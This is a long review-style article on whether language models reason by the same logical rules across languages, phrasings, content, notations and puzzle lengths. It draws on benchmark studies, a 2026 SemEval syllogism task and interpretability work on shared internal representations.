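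Another set of problems, written only in Chinese, includes pairs such as 不都 ("not all") and 都不 ("none"), which use the same two characters in reverse order. Translating the problems with such pairs into English raised Ministral-8B's score from 43 to 99 per cent and GLM-5.1's from 69 to 100. On problems with omitted subjects, objects or conditions, Ministral-8B rose from 20 to 100 per cent. English sentences usually need a subject, so DeepSeek-V3 had to work out who was meant when it translated the problems, which left Ministral-8B with less to infer.

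Wording also mattered within English. For the pattern "if P then R; if Q then S; P or Q; so R or S", Qwen3-8B scored 10 per cent and Qwen3-14B scored zero on an early English version. Both scored 100 after the researchers stated the relations more explicitly. The English scores for this pattern in the main results, 90 and 100, are close to those for the clearer version, so the researchers may have improved the English after seeing models fail. If they didn't improve the colloquial and rhetorical Chinese as much, the comparison favours English.

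### Evidence that misreading does not explain

Affirming the consequent produced a less tidy pattern. These are the shares of such arguments that each model correctly rejected:

| Model | English | Standard Chinese | Colloquial Chinese | Rhetorical Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 98% | 98% | 46% | 44% |
| Qwen3-32B | 100% | 96% | 96% | 96% |
| Ministral-8B | 30% | 84% | 94% | 84% |
| GLM-5.1 | 100% | 100% | 62% | 88% |

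Ministral-8B did far worse in English than in Chinese, so poor Chinese can't explain the gap. It may have treated English "if" as "if and only if". Or it may have been more likely to answer "no" in Chinese, since it scored only 24 per cent in standard Chinese on the equivalences, where the right answer is always "yes". Qwen3-32B came closest to what an invariant rule predicts, and it accepted every modus ponens argument in all six versions. But its answers on other fallacies varied between versions. It rejected 96 per cent of arguments that deny the antecedent ("if P then Q; not P; so not Q") in English, but 42 per cent in colloquial Chinese.

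On the difficult problems, back-translation into English raised some models' scores and lowered others. Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-14B gained more than 22 points over standard Chinese, but GLM-5.1 fell from 81.00 to 62.95 per cent. GLM-5.1 had scored 84.70 on the original English, so its scores on two English versions of the same problems differed by almost 22 points, while its scores on the original English and standard Chinese differed by less than 4. All five models did worse on the back-translated English than on the original, most likely because translation damaged some of the problems. For instance, a translator might turn a precise Chinese sentence into "Everybody admires someone", which is ambiguous because it can also mean that there is one person whom everybody admires. Zhou and colleagues compared a sample of translations with the Chinese but did not report an error rate.

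Even the improvement on general problems has two possible explanations. The model may have learned a sound rule but misread the Chinese, or it may understand the Chinese but have learned separate patterns of inference for each language, with better ones for English. Translating the problems into English would raise its score in either case. Asking the tested model to translate the problems it got wrong would help distinguish these explanations, because accurate translations would make misreading a less likely cause. Zhou and colleagues used a different model to translate, so their experiment can't separate the two.

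### Putting the effect before the cause

Languages also differ in how people usually order information. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) say in *Under the Shadow of Babel* that Chinese speakers normally mention a cause before its effect, while English speakers often use either order. To test whether models had picked up this habit, the team wrote 400 short causal chains in both languages. In one chain, a toaster heats up, the bread toasts and then an aroma spreads. The reversed version gives the aroma first, then the toasting that caused it, then the toaster heating up. In both versions, the model has to say what finally happens if the toaster heats up.

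Qwen1.5-1.8B-Chat, the model Wang and colleagues studied most closely, stopped one step short on the reversed Chinese version, answering that the bread toasts, but correctly added the aroma on the reversed English version. The researchers report that reversing the order reduced accuracy especially in Chinese, although the model's overall accuracy was about the same in both languages, at around 91 per cent.

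The researchers also measured the model's attention to each part of the sentence. The model gave more weight to causes in Chinese and to effects in English. In reversed Chinese sentences, it seemed to treat the opening phrase as the cause, even though that phrase described the final effect. The researchers conclude that the model learned the usual Chinese order and applied it too rigidly. But when it answered correctly, its internal activations were very similar across languages and orders.

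This is better evidence for language-bound patterns than a low overall score in Chinese would be, because the model could follow the same chain in Chinese when the cause came first. But the model could have misread the chain, taking the aroma to be the cause, and its inference from that misreading may have been fine. Reversing the order also required different connecting words, some of them awkward ("due to bread toasts"), so the order may not be the only reason for the errors. The main model is small and now old, though the researchers report language-specific patterns in several others, including one with 72 billion weights.

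### A premise in one language and a conclusion in another

If a model converts every sentence into a logical form that doesn't depend on language, it should be able to compare an Arabic premise with a French conclusion. In *Evaluating Trustworthy Multilingual Alignment in LLMs via Synthetic Natural Language Inference*, presented at a workshop in August 2026, Abdaljalil, Serpedin and colleagues tested six models on such code-switched problems. They generated English premises and conclusions from templates with words such as "all", "some" and "no", then machine-translated them into Arabic, German, French, Hindi and Swahili. The models had to say whether the premise entailed the conclusion, contradicted it or did neither. The three answers were equally common, so guessing would score 33.3 per cent.

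Most of the models scored close to chance. Llama-3-8B scored between 29.0 and 32.7 per cent on every mixed pair of languages, so it is impossible to tell whether mixing languages harmed its reasoning. Gemma-7B scored 17 per cent in English alone and up to 43 per cent on mixed pairs. Its English score is far below chance, which suggests a problem with the format of its answers or a strong preference for a wrong label. Its higher scores on mixed pairs are therefore not good evidence that mixing languages helped it reason.

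Only Fanar-9B, a multilingual model, was consistently well above chance. It scored 65 per cent when both sentences were in English, and these are some of its scores on mixed pairs:

| Language of premise | French conclusion | Arabic conclusion | Swahili conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 59.4% | 51.7% | 43.2% |
| German | 67.0% | 49.1% | 46.3% |
| Hindi | 48.3% | 48.5% | 44.6% |

Fanar-9B scored slightly higher with German premises and French conclusions than with English alone, so mixing languages did not by itself ruin its performance. By contrast, Foroutan and colleagues found that mBERT failed almost completely on new mixtures of languages. But Fanar-9B's accuracy clearly depended on which languages it had to connect, as we would expect if it had learned some of them better than others.

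The translations could also account for some of the differences. Abdaljalil and colleagues checked them with a program that rates how similar two sentences are in meaning, and average similarity ranged from 0.81 for Arabic to 0.91 for French. A translation that says "some" instead of "all" might still get a high rating, even though it would change the right answer. The researchers acknowledge that errors with such words remain possible.

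### Do related languages produce the same answers?

Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Multilingual Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, looked for a relationship between languages and answers across a wider range of languages. They tested models that write a chain of thought on general-knowledge questions in 15 languages and school maths in 11. For each pair of languages, they calculated

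consistency = (questions right in both languages) / (questions right in at least one).

If a model gets 80 of 100 questions right in English, 70 in German, and 65 in both, its consistency is 65/85, or about 0.76.

Consistency was significantly higher between two Indo-European languages, such as English and German, than between an Indo-European language and one from another family. Zhao and colleagues take this to suggest that models reason similarly in related languages. If they are right, a model's reasoning depends at least partly on the structure of the input language.

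However, their measure also depends on accuracy. One of their models, R1-Qwen-32B, got 78 per cent of the general-knowledge questions right in English, 70 per cent in German and 28 per cent in Yoruba. Even if it got every question it answered correctly in German or Yoruba right in English too, its consistency with English could be at most 0.90 for German and 0.36 for Yoruba. Several of the Indo-European languages they tested have a lot of written text, which tends to raise accuracy. A fairer test of the effect of language family would compare languages with similar accuracy. Indonesian would be a good choice because it belongs to another family and the same model got 72 per cent right in it.

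General-knowledge questions also test recall of facts, so low consistency on them is weak evidence about logic.

### The language a model reasons in

Many models write their chain of thought in English or Chinese whatever the language of the question, as Huang and colleagues' small model came to do with German problems. All these comparisons, however, assume that a model given a Swahili problem reasons in Swahili. A model that reasons in English may give the same verdict in Swahili and English because it followed the same English patterns both times, or different verdicts because it translated the Swahili badly.

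Shafique and Marchisio (2026), in *Hidden Language Consistency Phenomena in Reasoning LLMs*, published detailed figures on this in August 2026. They gave models maths problems in eight languages at four levels of difficulty, with an instruction to reason and answer in the language of the question. Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking never wrote its reasoning in Arabic when given Arabic problems, at any level. A smaller model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, obeyed the instruction on the easiest problems but usually abandoned it at the next level:

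| Language of the problem | Reasoned in that language: easiest level | Next level | Accuracy: easiest level | Next level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bengali | 97.9% | 1.6% | 47.5% | 50.9% |
| Swahili | 89.9% | 1.9% | 4.5% | 35.7% |
| Telugu | 99.2% | 11.7% | 22.9% | 41.9% |

Accuracy went up as the problems got harder. Shafique and Marchisio attribute this to the model's switch to a language it reasons in better. The explanation is plausible, especially for Swahili, where the model got almost nothing right until it stopped reasoning in Swahili. But the two difficulty levels contain different problems, and the harder ones may have more mathematical notation and less prose to misunderstand.

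The harder problems hardly tested this model's Swahili reasoning, so a test that reported only the final answers would wrongly suggest that this reasoning improves with difficulty.

### Forcing a model to reason in the question's language

Zhao and colleagues tested models on the same questions while varying the language they reasoned in. They first asked each model to think in the language of the question. They then forced it to do so by writing the first sentence of its chain of thought in that language. The table shows accuracy on the general-knowledge questions and, in brackets, the share of the reasoning that was in the question's language. R1-Llama-70B is a Llama model trained on reasoning written by another model, DeepSeek-R1.

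| Language of the question | Qwen3-14B, asked | Qwen3-14B, forced | R1-Llama-70B, asked | R1-Llama-70B, forced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 77% (96%) | 71% (96%) | 84% (95%) | 86% (95%) |
| German | 74% (1%) | 64% (89%) | 78% (5%) | 76% (81%) |
| Bengali | 69% (0%) | 52% (91%) | 51% (1%) | 62% (91%) |
| Swahili | 48% (2%) | 24% (96%) | 63% (6%) | 62% (90%) |

When asked to reason in German, Bengali or Swahili, Qwen3-14B almost never did. When the researchers forced it to reason in Swahili, its accuracy halved from 48 per cent to about what guessing would score if each question had four options. Its accuracy in English also fell by 6 points when forced, although it reasoned in English both times. The method of forcing may therefore do some harm itself, but that would not explain most of the loss in Swahili. The 48 per cent it scored when merely asked is thus a poor measure of how well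 it can reason in Swahili.

R1-Llama-70B, by contrast, lost only one point in Swahili and gained 11 in Bengali. Reasoning in English is therefore not always an advantage, even for a model that tends to use it. This result is closer to what we would expect if models followed the same logical rules in every language, but the questions tested knowledge more than deduction.

Zhao and colleagues also gave R1-Qwen-14B maths problems in one language together with the reasoning it had written for the same problems in another, and asked for immediate answers. It got 40 per cent of the Chinese problems right with its Telugu reasoning, and 87 per cent of the Telugu problems right with its Chinese reasoning. Its reasoning was evidently much worse in Telugu than in Chinese, and the language of the question mattered less.

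Part of the 87 per cent may come from copying, because a complete chain of thought usually contains the answer. When the researchers changed a number in the last sentence of the reasoning, the model gave that wrong number as its answer 26 per cent of the time in English and 59 per cent in Swahili. But copying doesn't explain why translating Swahili or Telugu reasoning into English usually raised accuracy, since the translation should have contained the same steps and the same answer.

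In *Disentangling Language Understanding and Reasoning Structures in Cross-lingual Chain-of-Thought Prompting*, Tran, Vu and colleagues (2025) found further signs of language-bound reasoning by switching off neurons in Llama 3.1 that were active mainly for one language. In the 8-billion-parameter version, switching off the Japanese neurons reduced accuracy on Japanese maths problems from 46.8 to 39.2 per cent, while switching off random neurons made almost no difference. These neurons might help the model write Japanese rather than reason in it, and accuracy could still fall because a model that can't write a step clearly can't build on it. In the 70-billion-parameter version, switching off the Japanese neurons lowered accuracy in Japanese by only 0.3 points.

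## The same form with different content, wording or length

A model that accepts every argument with a true conclusion will do so in any language. Researchers test for this shortcut by keeping the logical form fixed and changing the subject matter.

### Believable and unbelievable conclusions

The usual design combines two properties of an argument: whether it is valid, and whether its conclusion is believable. Poddar, Sahoo and Ghosh (2026), in *Understanding Syllogistic Reasoning in LLMs from Formal and Natural Language Perspectives*, illustrate the four combinations:

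| | Believable conclusion | Unbelievable conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Valid | All birds have feathers. Robins are birds. So robins have feathers. | All mammals walk. Whales are mammals. So whales walk. |
| Invalid | All flowers need water. Roses need water. So roses are flowers. | All insects need oxygen. Mice need oxygen. So mice are insects. |

Both invalid arguments have the same form, the syllogistic version of affirming the consequent. Someone who accepts the argument about roses and rejects the one about mice is not judging by form alone. Jonathan Evans, Julie Barston and Paul Pollard documented this habit in people in 1983. In 2022 Ishita Dasgupta and colleagues reported that language models showed similar effects of content.

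Poddar and colleagues tested 14 models, mostly from 2025. They started with 40 syllogisms and made three more versions of each: one with nonsense words ("All blargs are zimons"), one with the premises in reverse order, and one with both changes. The models averaged 81.7 per cent, but six scored above 95 per cent and five scored below 70. Gemini 2.5 Flash, which scored highest at 99.6 per cent, gave the same verdict on all four versions of a syllogism 99 per cent of the time. Llama 3.1 8B did so 52 per cent of the time.

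The researchers measured belief bias as a model's accuracy on problems where logic and belief agree minus its accuracy on problems where they conflict. The average difference was 10.8 points. Twelve models had a positive bias, but the four most accurate models had a bias below 2 points.

These figures are hard to interpret because the researchers counted nonsense conclusions as unbelievable. Their published totals imply that 64 of the 82 problems where logic and belief "agree" are invalid, compared with 20 of the 78 where they "conflict". A model that always answered "invalid" would score 78 per cent on the first group and 26 per cent on the second. It would appear to have a belief bias of 52 percentage points, even though its answers did not depend on the arguments' content.

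To see how much this matters, suppose each model accepted valid arguments and rejected invalid ones at its own average rates, whatever their content. The last column shows the bias we would then expect:

| Model | Valid arguments accepted | Measured bias | Expected without any content effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 16% | +46.9 | +43 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 47% | +31.6 | +23 |
| Qwen3-Next 80B Thinking | 43% | +28.0 | +30 |
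| Gemma 3 27B | 93% | −13.7 | −25 |

Llama 3.2 3B has the largest measured bias, but nearly all of it comes from a tendency to answer "invalid". Gemma 3 accepted most arguments of any kind, which makes its bias seem reversed. Allowing for that, it did better when logic and belief agreed, as people do.

The best models' answers matched the believability of the conclusion only about half the time, and Poddar and colleagues also conclude from this that these models are bad at judging plausibility. But the prompt asked only whether the conclusion followed. Logically correct answers to all 160 problems would match believability on 82 of them, or 51 per cent, and Gemini 2.5 Flash's answers matched on 52 per cent.

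### A competition in twelve languages

SemEval, a series of competitions in which research teams test their systems on the same data, held a contest on syllogisms in early 2026. In one training example, the premises are that not all canines are fish and that no fish are mammals. The conclusion, that every canine is a mammal, is true but doesn't follow from them. The organisers supplied 960 training examples, all in English. They tested systems in English and in a mixture of twelve languages: English, German, Spanish, French, Italian, Dutch, Portuguese, Russian, Chinese, Swahili, Bengali and Telugu. Each test had a version with irrelevant premises added.

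The organisers computed accuracy separately for the four combinations of validity and believability. If VB is the accuracy on valid arguments with believable conclusions, IU the accuracy on invalid ones with unbelievable conclusions, and so on, then

content effect = (|VB − VU| + |IB − IU| + |VB − IB| + |VU − IU|) / 4.

For the tests without irrelevant premises, the ranking used the score

score = accuracy / (1 + ln(1 + content effect)).

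Three imaginary systems with the same accuracy show how this works:

| VB | VU | IB | IU | Accuracy | Content effect | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 90 | 90 | 100 | 95 | 10 | 28 |
| 100 | 100 | 90 | 90 | 95 | 5 | 34 |
| 95 | 95 | 95 | 95 | 95 | 0 | 95 |

The system in the top row makes mistakes only when logic and belief conflict. The system in the middle row ignores believability, and its only fault is that it answers "valid" too often. It still has a content effect of 5 because half of the formula compares valid arguments with invalid ones.

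The score is also unstable. The English test had only 191 problems, about 48 in each group. The leaderboard in *ITLC at SemEval-2026 Task 11* (Muhamad, Lopo and colleagues, 2026) lists teams that scored 57.68 with a single wrong answer and another that scored 95.81 with four, apparently one in each group.

Kartáč, Onderková and colleagues (2026), in *UFAL-CUNI at SemEval-2026 Task 11*, worked out what the formula gives for a system that is equally accurate on every group. With true accuracy *a* and N problems per group, chance differences alone produce an expected content effect of about

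200 × √(a(1 − a) / (πN)).

For a system that is 98 per cent accurate, this is about 2.3, enough to cut its score to less than half that of a perfect system. In simulations of the English test, only four of the submitted systems had a content effect significantly different from chance. The rankings are therefore poor evidence of which systems were influenced by content, and accuracy is a better guide.

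### Judging directly or using a solver

Some teams asked a language model to judge an argument directly, while others had the model translate the argument into symbols and then used an ordinary program to judge it.

Kartáč and colleagues used Qwen3 4B, a small reasoning model, to translate sentences such as "No bikes are cars" into formulas, in this case one meaning "for every x, if x is a bike, then x is not a car". The theorem prover Prover9 then checked whether the conclusion followed. Muhamad and colleagues had Gemini 3 Flash rewrite each argument in sentences such as "All B are A", and their program looked up the argument's form in a table of the 24 valid forms. For arguments in other languages, a language model first translated the words that express the logic into English.

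In *HABIB_TAZ at SemEval-2026 Task 11*, Shaikh, Naqi and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned networks from the DeBERTa family, which label text as BERT does, on syllogisms generated from all 256 forms. They used no solver. For the multilingual test, they generated almost 390,000 examples, using separate sentence templates for each language.

| System | English | English, irrelevant premises | Twelve languages | Twelve languages, irrelevant premises |
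|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash, direct | 98.4% | 95.8% | 96.9% | 87.0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash with lookup table | 100% | 98.9% | 100% | 90.6% |
| Qwen3 4B, direct | 84.2% | 83.4% | 83.0% | 81.4% |
| Qwen3 4B with prover | 95.8% | 91.2% | 94.4% | 90.7% |
| Best fine-tuned DeBERTa, direct | 100% | 100% | 100% | 88.0% |

The Qwen3 figures come from Kartáč and colleagues' own validation problems, not the official test, so they are not directly comparable with the others.

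Without irrelevant premises, changing the language hardly affected the two models that judged directly: Gemini lost 1.6 points and Qwen3 lost 1.2. Qwen3's content effect was much larger, at 14.7 in English and 14.9 in the mixture of languages. Whether an argument was valid and believable thus affected Qwen3's answers more than the language it was written in. This fits a shortcut shared between languages better than separate patterns for each one. However, the model may have reasoned in English throughout, and these syllogisms are simpler than the rhetorical questions in ChLogic that models struggled with.

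Gemini made six errors in the multilingual test, one each in Spanish, Swahili, Portuguese, Dutch, Bengali and Russian. That is too few to rank the languages, and four of them (Spanish, Portuguese, Dutch and Russian) belong to the same family as English and have plenty of written text.

### What a solver's success shows about the model

Adding the theorem prover Prover9 raised Qwen3's accuracy in English by almost 12 points. This shows that the model can usually extract the logical form of a sentence, even when the sentence is absurd. Following an invariant rule requires both this ability and a procedure for drawing conclusions from the form. The gain does not show that the model follows such a procedure, because Prover9 draws the conclusions and is designed to follow its rules perfectly.

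Kartáč and colleagues tested the second ability by giving Qwen3 the formulas and asking it to judge them. Accuracy fell to 79.2 per cent, lower than when it judged the original sentences, and the content effect rose to 20.2. They conclude that models of this size translate well but reason badly. ChLogic suggested the opposite for larger models, whose errors often seemed to come from misreading. Qwen3 may have done poorly partly because the formulas still contained words such as "bird", so its knowledge of the world could interfere.

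A model that translates a whole argument at once might also adjust the translation to fit its own verdict, which the prover would then only confirm. To prevent this, Kartáč and colleagues had Qwen3 translate one sentence at a time, with only the earlier sentences and their formulas as context. When they let it translate everything together, accuracy was almost identical (95.81 against 95.83 per cent), so the model probably wasn't adjusting its translations much.

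*FregeLogic at SemEval 2026 Task 11* (Akinfaderin and Diallo, 2026) combines the two approaches. Five classifiers, built from three open models with different prompts, vote on each argument, and a solver decides only if the vote is three to two. This saves computation, but the solver can't correct a mistake shared by four or five classifiers, which a highly believable conclusion could easily cause.

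Training can also reduce the influence of content without a solver. Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *dutirshlee at SemEval-2026 Task 11*, fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on examples in which placeholders replaced the names of real things, and the model reached 96.3 per cent in English. Training on symbols worked less well in *SEF-CLGC at SemEval-2026 Task 11* (2026), where the best of several small models trained on a mixture of ordinary language and logical notation scored 27.8 on the competition's scale.

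Shaikh and colleagues' perfect scores are the most striking because their networks answered in one pass, without writing any steps. Ordinary fine-tuning on the generated examples was enough for a perfect score in English, but gave 91.2 per cent in twelve languages. To reach 100 per cent in the twelve languages, the researchers penalised the network for being more confident about some combinations of validity and believability than others, and added examples designed to defeat shortcuts based on repeated words.

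These networks must recognise a form in sentences with new nouns and varied phrasing, so they are not relying on whether the conclusion is believable. But training covered all 256 syllogistic forms, so a network could memorise which ones are valid without learning the rules that make them valid. BERT failed on SimpleLogic problems generated differently from those it was trained on. A similar test here would withhold some forms from training or chain several syllogisms together.

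### When the answer key is wrong

Some answers that the competition counted as errors were reasonable. Muhamad and colleagues use this argument, slightly reworded here, as their main example of Gemini being misled by a plausible conclusion:

- No bikes are cars.
- Every bike is a vehicle.
- So some vehicles are bikes.

Gemini classified the argument as valid, but the official answer is "invalid". The competition followed Aristotle in assuming that "every bike is a vehicle" implies that there are bikes. On that assumption, the conclusion follows from the second premise alone, so Gemini's answer was correct by the ordinary definition of validity. The argument is "invalid" only in the sense that it is not a proper syllogism, since "bikes" appears in all three sentences.

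Kartáč and colleagues found similar cases when they examined their own system's errors. They attributed six of its ten errors on the official English test to such differences between kinds of logic, and four to the model's translations. In their validation data, taken from the competition's training set, wrong labels caused ten of the 21 errors.

A Spanish example shows how translation can add to the problem. Its premises are that not every *llave* is an object and that every *llave inglesa* is a tool, and its conclusion is that some tools are not objects. *Llave* can mean a key or a wrench, while *llave inglesa* means only a wrench. The official answer, "valid", is right only if both terms mean the same thing. Gemini answered "invalid", which is correct if the first premise is about keys. It seems more likely that Gemini read the premise that way than that it misread "not every" as "no",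 as Muhamad and colleagues say. The argument would still be valid under that misreading, because if no wrench is an object and every wrench is a tool, then some tools are not objects. Their own table of valid forms includes this one.

Scores near 100 per cent therefore reflect agreement with a particular labelling convention as well as logical skill. A strong model makes so few errors that a handful of disputed labels can account for most of its apparent content effect.

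### Irrelevant premises in an unfamiliar language

An irrelevant premise makes an argument longer without adding reasoning steps. Like the extra rules in SimpleLogic, it can't make a valid argument invalid, so a model with an invariant rule should be able to ignore it.

Gemini lost 2.6 points when the organisers added irrelevant premises in English and 1.6 when they changed the language, but 11.4 when they did both. The DeBERTa networks were perfect with either change alone but scored at most 88 per cent with both. Researchers who tested only one change at a time would have missed this weakness. One team judged every argument in this test correctly, so the problems were solvable.

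One possible explanation is that models misread which terms match, rather than making errors in inference. Italian, for instance, uses *pianta* for "plant" and *piante* for "plants", so a model has to recognise that the two words refer to the same thing. That's easy to guess in an argument with two premises, but several extra premises on related topics create more ways to match the words wrongly.

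Shaikh and colleagues found some evidence for this by having ChatGPT translate the test into English. One network's accuracy rose from 84.9 to 89.1 per cent, and its content effect fell from 8.3 to 2.3. They had trained another network to give the same output for a simple English syllogism and for its versions in all twelve languages. Translation raised that network's accuracy only from 88.0 to 89.1 per cent. Training for agreement between languages had closed most of the gap between the original and translated tests, although it did not make the network more accurate in English.

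Part of the drop could again come from incorrect labels. Adding a premise can make an invalid argument valid. Muhamad and colleagues report that their system sometimes called an invalid argument valid because it had used one of the added premises. If that premise was in the text and the conclusion followed from it, the system was right.

### The same logic in another notation

Logical notation has no everyday subject matter or colloquial phrasing, so we might expect the choice of notation not to matter. But models are better at some notations than others. In a preliminary test with English arguments, Muhamad and colleagues compared several ways of rewriting them:

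| Form of the argument | Accuracy | Content effect |
|---|---|---|
| Original sentences | 92.1% | 10.6 |
| "All B are A" | 99.0% | 2.1 |
| First-order logic | 96.9% | 3.2 |
| Predicate-argument notation | 77.5% | 8.2 |

Kartáč and colleagues found a similar difference between two notations for the same formulas. Qwen3 did best when it wrote them in LaTeX, the typesetting language of most mathematics papers, and a simple program converted them for the prover. When it had to use Prover9's own notation, accuracy fell from 95.8 to 86.0 per cent, and 18 per cent of the formulas contained syntax errors. They had chosen LaTeX because it is common in training text. The model's ability to express a logical form depends on the notation, much as we would expect if it had learned each notation separately from however much text used it.

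The content effect also rose, from 2.3 to 12.2, although typing errors have nothing to do with belief. A prover can't derive a conclusion from a garbled formula, so the errors probably made the system reject valid arguments without changing how it judged invalid ones. That would increase the half of the measure that compares valid with invalid arguments.

Small changes to ordinary English also caused errors, but these were in understanding sentences rather than in working out what follows from them. When Gemini judged arguments directly, it wrongly rejected some valid ones containing phrases such as "a number of". Kartáč and colleagues' system interpreted "It is not true that any flower is a plant" as "not every flower is a plant", but the reading in the answer key was "no flower is a plant". Most English speakers would probably agree with the answer key.

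By contrast, replacing ordinary words with nonsense made little difference to the best models that Poddar and colleagues tested. Rabern and colleagues had found the same with *LogicSkills*. In strong models, logical words ("all", "some", "not") seem to cause errors more often than subject-matter words do.

### Renamed and lengthened puzzles

Syllogisms need only one or two steps, so they can't show how models handle longer reasoning. Researchers have used puzzles to test this, but they disagree about what the results mean.

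Blocksworld is a puzzle in which the solver must find a series of moves that rearranges stacks of blocks. In 2024 Karthik Valmeekam, Kaya Stechly and Subbarao Kambhampati tested OpenAI's o1-preview on ordinary Blocksworld problems and on a disguised version, in which unrelated words replaced the names of the moves and conditions. The two versions have the same solutions apart from the names. The model solved 97.8 per cent of the ordinary problems and 52.8 per cent of the disguised ones. It clearly depended on familiar names, but it could not have solved half of the disguised problems by recognising names alone.

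The best-known dispute about length began in June 2025, when Parshin Shojaee and colleagues at Apple published *The Illusion of Thinking*. They tested reasoning models on puzzles that could be made harder in steps, including the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a pile of disks from one peg to another without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. The models solved small versions, but beyond a certain size their accuracy fell to zero, and giving them the algorithm did not help. As the puzzles approached that size, the models also wrote less reasoning, although they had room to write more.

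Alex Lawsen replied within days. He pointed out that the researchers had required the models to list every move, so large puzzles ran into output length limits. Some of the river-crossing puzzles had no solution, yet the researchers had counted the models' answers as failures. When he instead asked for a program that would print the moves for a tower of 15 disks, the models did well.

A collapse in accuracy on larger Tower of Hanoi puzzles is also less informative than it looks, because longer solutions give a model more chances to make a mistake. A tower of n disks needs at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so each extra disk roughly doubles the length of the answer. Suppose a model follows the right procedure and gets each move right 99.9 per cent of the time, independently of the others. It will solve 88 per cent of puzzles with seven disks (127 moves), 36 per cent with ten (1,023 moves) and less than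 2 per cent with twelve (4,095 moves). Plotted against the number of disks, these results look like a sudden failure of reasoning, even though the error rate per move stays the same.

Neither the output limit nor this arithmetic explains all of the results. Shojaee and colleagues found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet could solve a Tower of Hanoi that needs 31 moves but failed at a solvable river-crossing puzzle that needs only 11. They suggest that the larger river-crossing puzzles are rare on the web, so the model may have seen few of them in training. If so, the model's familiarity with a puzzle mattered more than the number of moves. But the puzzles also have different rules, and legal moves may be harder to work out in one than in the other.

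A better test would keep the rules the same, vary the number of steps, and record where the first mistake occurs. A model that follows a sound procedure but sometimes slips should be about equally likely to slip at every step, while one whose procedure only works up to a familiar length should start to fail near the same step each time. The models in this dispute are now more than a year old, so the methods used to test them have more lasting value than their scores.

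### Proofs that a program has checked

Language models can also write proofs in formal languages such as Lean, where a program checks that every step follows from earlier ones by an accepted rule. A correct proof is much stronger evidence than a correct verdict because it is far harder to guess. The check also doesn't depend on whether a human reader finds the proof convincing.

The program certifies only the proof, not how the model found it. Suppose that at each step of a ten-step proof, a model has an even chance of choosing a valid move or a fallacy such as affirming the consequent. On average, only one attempt in 1,024 will be correct throughout. But if the model makes 5,000 attempts and the checker discards the failures, the chance of at least one correct proof is over 99 per cent. That proof is as sound as a careful logician's, even though the model that wrote it reasons very badly.

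To learn about the model, we would need to know how many attempts it made, how many the checker rejected, and whether the model used the error messages to correct itself. If a large share of its first attempts at unfamiliar theorems pass, that is hard to explain unless the model has learned something close to the rules. Even then, the rules could be tied to Lean's notation, and the same model might still affirm the consequent in a Swahili sentence about rain. Qwen3's performance also depended on notation, as it was better at writing formulas in LaTeX than in Prover9's notation.

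A test of validity also has to show whether a model recognises invalid arguments, and proofs alone can't show this. Xia and colleagues' models, for example, worked only on conclusions that had a proof. A model that fails to find a proof may have recognised that the conclusion doesn't follow, or may have searched badly. To show that it recognises that an argument is invalid, it has to produce a counterexample, such as the garden hose. A program can check counterexamples too, as in Rabern and colleagues' countermodel task.

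The checker also doesn't test whether the formal statement matches the original sentence. If a model translates "not every flower is a plant" as "no flower is a plant", a program can verify a proof of the wrong claim. Someone still has to compare the formula with the original sentence, and many of the remaining disagreements in the syllogism experiments were about whether the two matched.

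## What is shared between languages inside the model

Researchers who have a model's weights can study how it reaches an answer by looking at its activations, the numbers it computes at each layer. The model's answers don't show this, and neither do proofs checked by a program. If a model extracts the logical form of Chinese and English arguments and applies the same procedure to both, some part of its activations should depend on an argument's form but not on its language.

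### Reading activations and changing them

Qwen3-8B, an open model with 36 layers, computes 4,096 numbers for every token at each layer. These numbers are the coordinates of a point in a 4,096-dimensional space. Texts that share a property, such as being in French, often differ from other texts along the same direction in this space. A few directions together define a subspace.

Researchers can read activations by training a probe, a simple classifier that uses them to predict some property of the text. If a probe trained to identify valid arguments in English also identifies them in Chinese, the activations for the two languages must share something that correlates with validity. Researchers also measure how similar two directions are, usually by cosine similarity, which is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles.

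However, a model may not use the information that a probe finds. In *Can Activation Steering Generalize Across Languages?*, Maraia, Ranaldi and colleagues (2026) trained probes to classify English syllogisms as valid or invalid. A probe on Mistral-7B's activations classified 93 per cent correctly, but the model itself answered only 64 per cent correctly.

To find out what a model uses, researchers have to change its activations and see whether its output changes. There are three common ways to do this:

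- Ablation removes part of an activation, for example by replacing it with an average.
- Patching replaces part of an activation with the same part from a different text.
- Steering adds a chosen vector to the activation.

If a researcher patches part of a model's activation on a valid argument into its processing of an invalid one, and the model's verdict changes to "valid", then the verdict must depend on something in that part. But a large enough disturbance will change any model's answers, so the researcher also needs to check that the model's other abilities are intact.

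### The opposite of "small" in three languages

In 2025 Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese, and looked for features, which are patterns of activity that correspond to recognisable concepts. Features for smallness and for opposites were active in all three languages, while other features determined the language of the answer. When the researchers replaced the features for opposites with features for synonyms, the model gave a synonym in each language.

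This is good evidence that the model uses some of the same concepts in all three languages. But finding the opposite of a word requires knowledge of meanings, not an inference from premises. A model could share all its concepts between languages and still make logical errors, such as affirming the consequent, in every one of them.

### One inference in six notations

In *Beyond Language*, Yuan and Su (2026) looked for something shared between notations as well as languages. They chose 18 concepts, including modus ponens, syllogisms, modular arithmetic and mental rotation, and wrote three examples of each in six forms: English, Chinese, French, Python code, mathematical notation and a structured list of steps. They recorded the activations of five models (1.6 to 8 billion weights) at the last token of each text.

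The form of a text influenced its activations much more than the concept did. Across all pairs of texts, similarity in activations had a correlation of 0.43 to 0.53 with sharing a form, depending on the model, and 0.10 to 0.20 with sharing a concept. Even so, probes trained to identify the concept in one form were right 33 to 60 per cent of the time in another, compared with 5.6 per cent for guessing.

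To isolate what the forms had in common, Yuan and Su averaged each concept's activations over all its texts and found the ten directions along which these averages differed most. Within this ten-dimensional subspace, texts grouped by concept and hardly at all by form, partly because averaging over forms removes most of the differences between them. As a better test, the researchers defined the subspace using only half the concepts. Probes still identified the other half 29 to 36 per cent of the time in the three models with detailed results.

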